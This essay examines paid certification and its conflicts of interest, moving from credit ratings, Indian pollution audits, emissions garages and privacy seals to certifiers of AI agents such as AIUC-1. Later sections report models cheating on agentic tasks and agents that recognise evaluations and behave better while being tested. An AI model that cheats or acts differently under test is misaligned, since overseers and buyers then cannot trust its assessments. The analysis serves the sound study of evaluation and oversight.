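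The conflict of interest has persisted since the crisis, even in corporate ratings. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied companies with loans whose interest rate rises immediately if the company's rating falls. They found that agencies were less likely to downgrade these companies, and slower to do so, when a downgrade would raise their borrowing costs. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. It was not explained by the companies' choice of loan, changes in their debts or attempts to hide information.

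The banks that made these loans charged for the risk of a biased rating, and were more likely to sell loans on when the conflict of interest was greater. The investors who bought the loans did not fully allow for that risk. By then the agencies had settled government claims over their conduct before the crisis, S&P for $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's for about $864 million in 2017. Herpfer and Maturana find that the settlements did not stop the agencies from inflating ratings. Penalties that came about ten years late, and for a different product, apparently did little to change everyday decisions about downgrades.

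Reliance on ratings has also survived in insurance. The Dodd-Frank Act's instructions went to federal regulators, but US states regulate insurers, and their capital rules still use ratings. Life insurers now hold many private loans with ratings that the agency shares only with the parties involved. In November 2025 Colm Kelleher, the chairman of the bank UBS, warned that insurers were shopping for ratings among small agencies, and compared this with the subprime market in 2007. Banks compete with private lenders, so Kelleher was not neutral, and his warning was about incentives rather than measured losses. But an unpublished rating is harder for outsiders to check, so the agency puts less of its reputation at risk. Since January 2026 the state regulators' association has had a procedure for challenging individual ratings that its analysts think are too high.

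### When ratings are likely to inflate

Mortgage ratings failed much worse than corporate ratings because four conditions came together. The first is a small number of large clients. An agency that offends one manufacturer loses a fee every few years, but one that offended Merrill Lynch could have lost a steady flow of deals. The second is a complex product, which makes honest raters disagree more and makes it harder for outsiders to catch a dishonest one.

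The third condition is that losses are rare and arrive together. Suppose an inflated rating earns an agency $500,000 in extra business now, and clients would withdraw $2 million of business if they found out. At an interest rate of 10%, the present value of that future loss is as follows.

| When the bad rating comes to light | Cost to the agency in today's money | Is inflating the rating profitable? |
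|---|---|---|
| After one year | $1.82 million | No |
| With a 5% chance each year | $667,000 | No, but only just |
| With a 5% chance each year, when rival agencies are exposed too and half the clients stay | $333,000 | Yes |

The last row resembles what happened after 2008. All three agencies had rated mortgage securities too highly, so an issuer that had lost faith in one had no obviously better agency to turn to. Raters of AI agents could face similar incentives if many agents run on the same model and a single fault affects them all.

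The fourth condition is that users need a rating more than they need it to be accurate. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", since issuers want high ratings and investors do not want downgrades. Much like those investors, a deployer that needed a certificate only to satisfy its insurer or purchasing department would have little reason to pay more for a stricter assessor.

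## Do inspectors tell the truth about the firms that pay them?

A second inspector can check a factory inspector's report within days, whereas investors learned that mortgage ratings were wrong only after a housing slump. Researchers have therefore been able to measure how often factory inspectors give false results and what makes them stop. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat.

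### An experiment with polluting factories

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the factory chooses and pays. The auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the air and wastewater. The rules limit an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and allow the regulator to strike off an auditor that files an inaccurate report.

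*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state regulator, that tested a different arrangement. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees ($800). At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

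The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
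- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors that this might happen.

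At the ordinary plants, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. 73% of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. An auditor who wanted to invent a passing result without attracting attention would choose a number in that band.

The next table covers all the pollutants, using the study's regression estimates.

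| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false passes. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so better auditors do not explain the change.

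The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference. Capping their readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

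The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants were also the most likely to be punished after an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. Similarly, an honest assessment of an AI agent would do little to improve the agent if customers and insurers ignored everything short of a disaster.

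### Which part of the new system worked?

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four parts contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. But pay for accuracy began only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. The pollution that auditors reported at these plants had been falling during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, while the other plants had no such jump. Something else could have changed at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the random comparison.

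Re-inspection probably mattered too. Auditors reported more accurately at ordinary plants when the engineers had recently checked one of their clients, apparently because the auditors realized it could happen again. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

A higher fee alone would probably have achieved little. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor saved about 26,000 rupees ($520) per plant in travel and laboratory work if it invented the readings. Even in the second year, an auditor that fell from the top pay band to the bottom lost only 17,500 rupees ($350) per audit. The fear of losing future work or the license probably made up the difference. Auditors could lose their licenses under the old system too, but that threat did little when nobody repeated their measurements (in the deterrence condition, B was large but p was close to zero).

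The researchers roughly estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They followed it for only two years, and warn that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### When inspectors compete for customers

In New York State, drivers choose which garage tests their car's emissions. Because the state sets the price, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, garages can't undercut each other, but they can attract customers by passing their cars.

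*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance that a car passed by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 points after adjusting for the car's model, age, mileage and location. Because only 7% of cars failed, each extra competitor meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

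Garages were not placed at random, so areas with many garages might differ in other ways. But some facilities test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also had little effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages, and a larger effect for models whose results are easier to manipulate. Together, these comparisons are fairly strong evidence that garages competed by being lenient. New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most lenient.

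The test fee is a small part of what a garage can lose by failing a car. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate of over $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, and garages typically keep about half of that revenue as gross profit. A garage that loses the Jeep's owner as a customer over an $11 test could lose about $1,100 a year in gross profit. An assessor of AI agents that also sells consulting or security software to providers would be similarly tempted to pass their agents.

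Competition need not have this effect. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) presents a model in which markets with many small firms resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specializing, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. For example, an assessor might specialize in strict tests for banks. Even in Gujarat, there was some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

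### The seal that untrustworthy websites wanted

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites with and without the seal, using data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed, then installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

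Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of the more than half a million sites without it. The difference remained after adjusting for traffic and type of site, and when comparing only sites complex enough to offer downloads or email forms.

Economists call this adverse selection. A site that plans to misuse its visitors' email addresses has a lot to gain from looking safe, so if the seal is easy to get, such sites will be especially keen to buy it. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

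P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site)

In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's tests also used different standards from TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a site to send hundreds of emails a week, so the results show that the seal was a poor guide to safety, but not that the sites broke TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims could be true even if the seal attracted untrustworthy sites. TRUSTe had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

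The payment arrangement does not explain these results by itself. A competing seal, BBBOnLine, also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year to TRUSTe's $7,999. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the data were untrustworthy, though with so few sites, the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. But BBBOnLine's checks were slow, it reported issuing only 631 certificates, and it later closed the program to new applicants.

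Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for negligence. TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certifications, so users cheated by a certified site would have had trouble claiming anything from TRUSTe. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, charged TRUSTe with skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to settle the charges for $200,000, which was less than the price of 26 of its most expensive seals.

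### What a SOC 2 report covers

Companies that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the seller's controls over customer data. SOC 2 reports are probably the closest commercial precedent for certifying AI agents, and people often compare AIUC-1, a standard for agents, with them. The seller chooses and pays the accounting firm, as factories chose and paid their auditors under Gujarat's old system.

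The seller also chooses which of its systems the auditor examines and against which criteria. The security criteria are compulsory, while those for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

An honest report can therefore miss what a buyer cares about. The provider of the furniture maker's purchasing agent could get a clean SOC 2 report on the servers that store customer records. The auditor might confirm that former employees can no longer log in and that the provider encrypts its backups. Neither finding would show whether the agent pays only approved companies. If the furniture maker asked only whether the provider "has SOC 2", it would not notice this gap.

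In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells software to automate this process, of producing false evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them and using audit firms that approved whatever they received (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, discusses the allegation that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical. Some repetition is normal because these reports use standard wording, but auditors who had tested hundreds of different companies should have found different things.

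These are allegations, not findings by a court or regulator, and Chio runs a software company himself. Delve said on April 4 that cybersecurity and forensic investigations had kept it from commenting earlier, according to an Economic Times report carried by Infinity Compliance (2026). The same report says Delve has parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certifications may face the legal consequences if those certifications are flawed. The problem may extend beyond one company. Kelly's *Rubber-Stamp Audits* (2026), in the internal auditors' trade magazine, urges boards to question "SOC audit mills" that sell cheap assurance. One warning sign, from Gujarat, is a report that costs less than the testing it describes, because the auditor may not have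 done the testing.

Nobody seems to have repeated a random sample of SOC 2 audits the way the engineers repeated pollution readings, so it is unclear how many reports are wrong. Sellers usually share the reports only with current and prospective customers under a confidentiality agreement, which makes outside checks harder.

### Why Underwriters Laboratories kept its standing

Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, has tested products since 1894 and is still widely trusted, although manufacturers pay it to test their goods. William Merrill founded it with money from fire insurers, who were worried about the new electrical equipment in the buildings they covered. If the laboratory approved a dangerous lamp, the insurers would have to pay for the fire. They therefore had a good reason to want strict tests, unlike TRUSTe's customers or the issuers of mortgage bonds.

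UL also keeps checking products after it approves them. Its inspectors visit factories unannounced to see whether the goods on the production line still match the sample UL tested, and a manufacturer that fails can lose the right to use the UL mark. Insurers, building inspectors and large retailers came to expect the mark, so losing it could be very expensive. For much of its history, UL also had few serious rivals in the United States, so a manufacturer that disliked its verdict had few other places to go.

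The evidence that UL made people safer is weaker than UL's reputation suggests. Hair dryers are one of the better cases. UL's standard began to require protection against electrocution in water in 1987, and a stricter version took effect in 1991. US deaths from hair dryers falling into water then dropped from more than a dozen a year to very few. This suggests that the standard worked, but it doesn't show how much UL's inspections added. The long decline in house fires is even harder to credit to UL, because smoke alarms also became common and fewer people smoked.

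The system has also failed. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, a maker of circuit breakers, disclosed that the company had used deceptive practices to get UL's approval. By then its breakers were in many American homes.

Some of the demand for UL's mark exists because electrical codes and workplace regulations often require approved equipment. As with credit ratings, this demand could continue even if the testing got worse. Since 1988 a federal program has recognized competing laboratories, and UL's testing business became a for-profit company in 2012 and listed its shares in 2024. UL built its record largely under conditions that a new certifier of AI agents would not have.

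### What makes an inspector stricter

| Feature | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody other than the inspected firm assigns the inspector | Gujarat; the New York garages, which were more lenient when customers could easily leave | Fairly strong, but nobody has tested assignment alone |
| The fee comes from a central fund | Gujarat; but BBBOnLine seems to have done better than TRUSTe although both charged the sites they certified | Weak on its own |
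| A second inspector repeats a random sample | Gujarat, including the response of auditors at ordinary plants | Fairly strong, but not tested alone |
| Accurate inspectors earn more | The jump in reported pollution when Gujarat's bonuses began | Moderate |
| The inspector is liable for mistakes | Mostly theory | Weak |

These features depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient ones would get more work even if a central fund paid them. Liability works only if somebody discovers the mistake, so re-inspection is probably the most useful addition to a scheme in which providers still pay. A certifier of AI agents could set aside part of every fee to have a rival repeat one assessment in five, and publish how often the results differed. If a repeat cost as much as the original, this would add 20% to the price.

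Repeating a test on an AI agent is harder than taking a second sample of wastewater. The agent may behave differently from one run to the next, so the second assessor would need many runs to tell a careless assessment from bad luck. The provider may also have changed the underlying model between the two assessments. If the second assessor found in March that the agent paid unlisted companies, it would need a copy of the version tested in January to know whether the first assessor had missed the fault.

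## Who certifies and rates AI agents, and who pays?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells AIUC-1, the most prominent certificate for AI agents. Providers pay for their own certification, as factories in Gujarat paid their own auditors. But AIUC also sells insurance on agents, and its founders argue that this gives it a reason to be strict. Other organizations certify a provider's procedures or publish results of tests that no provider requested. A 2025 proposal would protect certified AI companies from lawsuits.

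### How a provider gets an AIUC-1 certificate

The start-up AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee, and his cofounder Rajiv Dattani was chief operating officer of METR. AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

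The certificate requires more than 50 safeguards, called controls, in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. A control might be a filter that catches invented answers or a plan for handling incidents. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has long written about such certificates, describes the controls in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kvist said AIUC derives its tests from a database of failures, such as when Air Canada's chatbot made up a refund policy. The podcast's host had invested in AIUC.

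AIUC first compares the provider's safeguards with the standard. According to Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, AIUC then helps the provider fix any gaps and tests the safeguards by attacking the agent. Finally, Schellman or another auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that there are more than 5,000 test scenarios, though many are variants of the same attack.

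The podcast's host suggested that the price ran from five figures to six, and Kvist said that was broadly correct. He also said that the amount of testing depends on how much assurance the market will pay for, but the market in Gujarat paid for too little.

In February 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs bought what AIUC called the world's first insurance policy for an AI agent, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). The policy covers leaked data and financial losses from invented answers. ElevenLabs was the first company to earn AIUC's certificate, and Mindgard lists it among the standard's technical advisers. Dattani said AIUC takes suggestions from the companies it certifies because they know which safeguards work in practice. That is sensible, but it also means that some companies help write the standard they are certified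 against.

In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' body that governs SOC 2, announced a partnership with AIUC. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes a joint offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. AICPA's involvement could bring in accountants used to professional rules on independence. But SOC 2 has the same payment arrangement, so the partnership does not by itself remove the conflict of interest.

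### One company writes the standard, runs the tests and sells the insurance

Goldman quotes Kvist's case for outside testing: "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." AIUC is independent in that it doesn't build the agents it tests, but the companies that have their agents tested pay the fees. By contrast, car insurers fund the institute that runs the best-known insurer-backed crash tests in the United States, and the institute normally buys the cars itself.

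The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that AIUC has conflicts of interest at every step of its business, because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certified providers can buy. Zeltser reports Korman's argument and compares the arrangement to issuer-pays credit ratings. AIUC also helps providers prepare for the tests, which creates another conflict, because failing a provider could partly mean finding fault with its own work. Dattani said that AIUC had to work "in a much more hands-on way" with its smallest customer, which had two or three employees, to put the required safeguards in place.

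Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, never as an adviser, so someone outside AIUC reviews the evidence. But the provider chooses the auditor, and it has a growing number to choose from. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation in May, Sensiba has it too, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises the same certificate. As with New York's garages, an auditor known to be strict could lose customers to a more lenient one. AIUC could prevent this by withdrawing a lenient auditor's accreditation, but it would then lose the certificates that auditor brings in.

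Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the provider also decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. If the provider of the furniture maker's purchasing agent also sold a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries, it could have only the chatbot certified and put the certificate on its home page without saying anything false. The furniture maker would have to read the report to learn that the audit did not cover the agent that makes payments.

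A buyer should ask to see the tests as well as the report, because accounts of what the standard requires differ. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains, while Mindgard writes that the safety domain requires attacks on the live agent. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, which might explain the difference.

### What AIUC loses when a certified agent fails

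Kvist responds to the comparison with credit ratings by arguing that Moody's had no money at stake when its ratings failed, apart from the value of its customers' trust. He argues that AIUC would lose money if its testing were lax, because of its insurance business. The strength of this argument depends on how much of a loss AIUC would bear.

Insurers, not AIUC, pay the claims. In the podcast, Dattani said AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of an insurer with a large balance sheet. Mindgard reports that AIUC now works this way and that Beazley is one of the insurers backing its policies. The policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. AIUC earns a commission on the premiums, and part of its pay depends on how profitable the policies are for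 the insurer. Dattani said AIUC would earn much less or nothing after large losses.

AIUC does not seem to have published its commission rates. For illustration, suppose it charges a provider $100,000 for certification and sells it a policy with a premium of $200,000. AIUC keeps 10% of the premium whatever happens, and another 15% as a bonus if total losses stay low. It has 50 such policies, so a large loss on one of them would cost it the bonus on all 50, which is $1.5 million. If AIUC passes a doubtful provider and nothing goes wrong, it earns $150,000. It therefore gains on average from passing the provider as long as the chance of a large loss is below

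$150,000 ÷ $1,500,000 = 10%

A company that collected the fee and the whole premium but had to pay a $20 million loss itself would refuse the same provider if the chance of that loss were above 1.5% ($300,000 ÷ $20 million). AIUC's threshold would be 10% whether the loss was $5 million or $50 million, because AIUC cannot lose more than its bonus. This puts it in much the same position as a judgment-proof company.

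Kvist added that large losses would drive AIUC out of business because insurers would stop working with it. This argument is stronger than the one about commission. If losing its insurer would cost AIUC another $5 million in future profits, its threshold would drop from 10% to 2.3%. But an insurer might not leave over one loss that could have been bad luck, or AIUC might find another insurer wanting to enter a growing market. Even sureties, which pay claims themselves, have relaxed their standards when competing for business.

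The insurer has much more at stake than AIUC does, so it has good reason to check AIUC's work. A buyer might therefore learn more from hearing that Beazley had reviewed the tests on a particular agent than from the certificate.

None of this applies to a provider that buys the certificate without the insurance. Mindgard says companies may buy insurance after certification, and Dattani expects many low-risk uses will go uninsured. If a certified but uninsured agent fails, AIUC loses only some of its reputation, which is all Moody's had at stake.

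### Certifying the company instead of the agent

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organizations manage AI. An auditor might check that the provider has assigned responsibility for its agents, assessed their risks and set up a process for learning from incidents. The auditor would not test whether the purchasing agent pays companies that are not on the approved list. UL Solutions, the testing company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, states in its *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) that certification to the standard is no "guarantee of safety, legality, or performance of any specific AI system".

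ISO 42001 certification has one clear advantage over AIUC-1: an outside body checks the auditors, whereas AIUC accredits its own. Sensiba holds its accreditation from ANAB, a US accreditation board that first accredited an auditor for ISO 42001 in September 2024. A company still chooses and pays its auditor, but the outside check should make it harder for a careless auditor to stay in business. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both certificates, because good management and good conduct are different things.

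UL Solutions also sells a certificate for AI products, which is closer to AIUC-1. Under its *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026), the certificate is valid for three years, which is a long time to rely on one assessment of an AI product. The terms also let UL write the criteria for a product if none exist. UL would then be setting the criteria, assessing the product against them and collecting the fee, although it would not also earn commission on an insurance policy.

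### A ranking that the labs did not order

Gray Swan, a security start-up, publishes the results of its own safety tests in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in early December 2026. The company measured how often AI models working as agents cheated on their tasks across 25 scenarios. The rates below come from the tracker and from a December 2026 report on its results by the Chinese financial news site East Money.

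| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These results are more useful to a buyer than a pass mark because all the models took the same tests and the bad results are public. A different set of 25 scenarios might change the order of the top three, but it probably would not bring Grok 4.7 close to them. A developer's name is a poor guide to how a model will do, since Google has one model near the top and another at the bottom. But the tracker tests models rather than the agents that deployers buy, which have their own instructions, tools and permissions.

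Gray Swan has some ties to the industry it rates. It sells security testing, and Anthropic used a Gray Swan tool to attack earlier Claude models, according to Anthropic's safety reports. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's model came first in the ranking. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dattani also named Gray Swan among the groups that advise AIUC on its standard. There is no evidence that these ties affected the results, and Google had no chance to withhold the poor marks that one of its models received in the tracker. It is unclear who pays for the tracker and whether any of the labs contribute. Gray Swan could answer most of the doubts by letting a rival repeat some of the scenarios.

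### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Labs can ignore a ranking without penalty. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes giving them a strong reason to accept oversight. A government would authorize private bodies to certify the companies that develop the most advanced models. Joining would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over harm) when customers misuse their models. Several bodies would compete on cost, standards and methods of checking.

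Ball argues that government agencies would be too slow to regulate AI and that competition would show which approach works best. He would certify companies instead of individual models because models change so often. He acknowledges the danger of a race to the bottom, and his proposal includes safeguards against it.

The protection from lawsuits increases that danger. Suppose it is worth $10 million a year to a developer. The developer gains $2 million by joining a strict body that requires $8 million of safeguards, and $9 million by joining a lenient one that requires $1 million. As with credit ratings, the certificate can be valuable even if buyers learn nothing from it. The government would have to supervise the certifiers closely, which requires some of the expertise that Ball thinks governments lack. It could also revoke a careless certifier's license and end the legal protection of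 every developer that relied on it, which would give developers a reason to avoid lenient certifiers.

The offer also works only if developers expect to lose lawsuits. If US courts are as unlikely to impose strict liability as Ryan Calo thinks, a developer might not pay much for protection from lawsuits. That protection would come at victims' expense. If a thief used a certified developer's model to rob the furniture maker, the furniture maker might have no claim against the developer, even if better safeguards would have stopped the thief.

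A California bill, SB 813, took a similar approach in 2025. Developers that met the standards of an approved private body would have received some protection in court. The bill stalled in the state senate's appropriations committee that May. Dattani objected that it did not force the companies creating the risk to bear it, and he warned against giving them "too many free passes". The objection is a good one, although AIUC has a commercial interest in it, because a company that nobody can sue needs less liability insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a later report from a Washington think tank, recommends that governments license certifiers, mainly so that insurers can price AI risks.

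### Agents that recognize a test

All these schemes except ISO 42001 depend heavily on tests, which are a poor guide to an agent that behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while a test was running. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

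In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well be better at recognizing tests. Test awareness also makes it harder to interpret Claude Opus 5.5's good conduct in AISI's replay of the hacking incident.

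An agent that behaves better when it recognizes a test could earn a certificate even if it fails to recognize some tests. Suppose an agent pays an unlisted company in 5% of real sessions but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the assessor would see this violation in 1% of tests. The agent would pass if the limit for a certificate was 2%, although its real rate was two and a half times that limit.

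An assessor can reduce the problem by making tests look more like real work. Schellman says AIUC tests agents in production, the system that customers use. Kvist said AIUC was also experimenting with certificates for a single deployment, such as a bank's customer-service agent with the bank's own policies. An assessor could also replay recordings of ordinary sessions with one detail changed, such as the payee's name. But it can't test everything this way, because a convincing test of a large fraudulent payment needs a payment system that appears to move real money.

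### Publishing only the best result

A provider can also get a flattering result from an honestly run test by taking it several times. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranked models by having users choose between two anonymous answers. Some companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

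A provider could game a certificate the same way, by taking the test repeatedly in private and showing buyers only the best result. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of its runs, and the certificate allows at most two violations in 100 test runs. The agent has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. Ten private attempts raise the chance of at least one pass to about 72% without making the agent any safer.

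Private tests also let a provider find and repair faults. Mindgard advises companies to test between AIUC's quarterly checks so that they "fail privately" and have time to fix the problem. Retesting an agent after a repair is different from retrying without changes until it passes. A certifier could address this by using new scenarios for each attempt and reporting the number of attempts, including failed ones, so that buyers could tell whether an agent passed on its first try or its tenth.

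### When the model changes

A certificate describes the agent that the assessor tested. If the provider replaces the underlying model, gives the agent access to a bank account or rewrites its instructions, the test results may no longer apply, even if the certificate remains formally valid. A provider that switched from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money would go from a model that cheated in 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs to one that cheated in 62.8%. A provider that rents its model may not control when the model changes, because developers eventually retire old versions.

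Ball writes that developers already adjust their models almost weekly. At that rate, an agent could go through about 13 versions between AIUC's quarterly tests and more than 150 during UL's three-year certificate. Most changes would be harmless, but nobody can tell which ones without rerunning the tests.

CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists internal testing before system changes among the standard's controls. That helps, but the provider is assessing its own update until the next quarterly test. Mindgard found no published procedure for what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test, so a buyer may not know whether the certificate is suspended or how long the provider has to fix the fault. The certificate could name the exact versions of the model, instructions and tools, and lapse automatically if any of them changed before the assessor had rerun a core set of tests. Having a person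 review every result would be expensive, but a program can check many simple rules, such as whether the agent paid only approved companies.

Buyers also need somewhere to look up a certificate's current status. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lets companies add AIUC-1 certification to their entries in its public registry. The registry would be more useful if it also showed the version tested, the date of the last retest and any failures.

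### How the schemes compare

The four rows after the payer list conditions that helped inflate credit ratings, and the last four list possible remedies drawn from inspection markets.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO 42001 | Gray Swan's tracker | Ball's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The provider | The company seeking the certificate | Unclear | Probably the developer |
| A few large clients | Not necessarily, but larger companies pay more | Unlikely | Possibly, if labs buy other services | Yes, few companies build the most advanced models |
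| A complex product | Yes | Less so, since auditors check procedures | Yes | Yes |
| Rare losses that arrive together | Yes, if many agents share a model | Yes, but buyers may not blame the certificate | Less so, since cheating shows up in the tests | Yes |
| Users who need the certificate more than they need it to be accurate | Likely, if purchasing departments require it | Likely, for the same reason | Not so far | Yes, it brings legal protection |
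| Somebody else chooses the assessor | No | No | Yes, Gray Swan chooses whom to test | No |
| A second assessor repeats the work | No, AIUC does its own retests | Partly, an outside body checks auditors | None known | Depends on government supervision |
| Accurate assessors earn more | Partly, through commission | No | No | Not by itself |
| The assessor pays for mistakes | Partly, up to its commission | Rarely | No | Possible, through loss of its license |

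AIUC-1 has more of the remedies than its critics' comparison with credit ratings suggests, but it lacks the two with the best evidence behind them, which are having someone other than the provider choose the auditor and having a second assessor check the results. AIUC could add both without changing its business model, by assigning auditors itself and paying a competitor such as UL Solutions to repeat one in five technical tests. The AICPA partnership would be a natural place to start, since AICPA already has authority over many of the firms involved.

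### Do certified agents cause fewer incidents?

No study seems to have linked any of these certificates to fewer incidents. Adoption of AIUC-1, even by many large and careful companies, is not evidence that it reduces them. KPMG, for example, has announced that it was the first Big Four accounting firm with a certified AI capability. A large firm may seek the certificate because its controls are already good, in which case it would have had few incidents anyway. Less trustworthy firms can also be more likely to seek a certificate, as they were with TRUSTe's seal.

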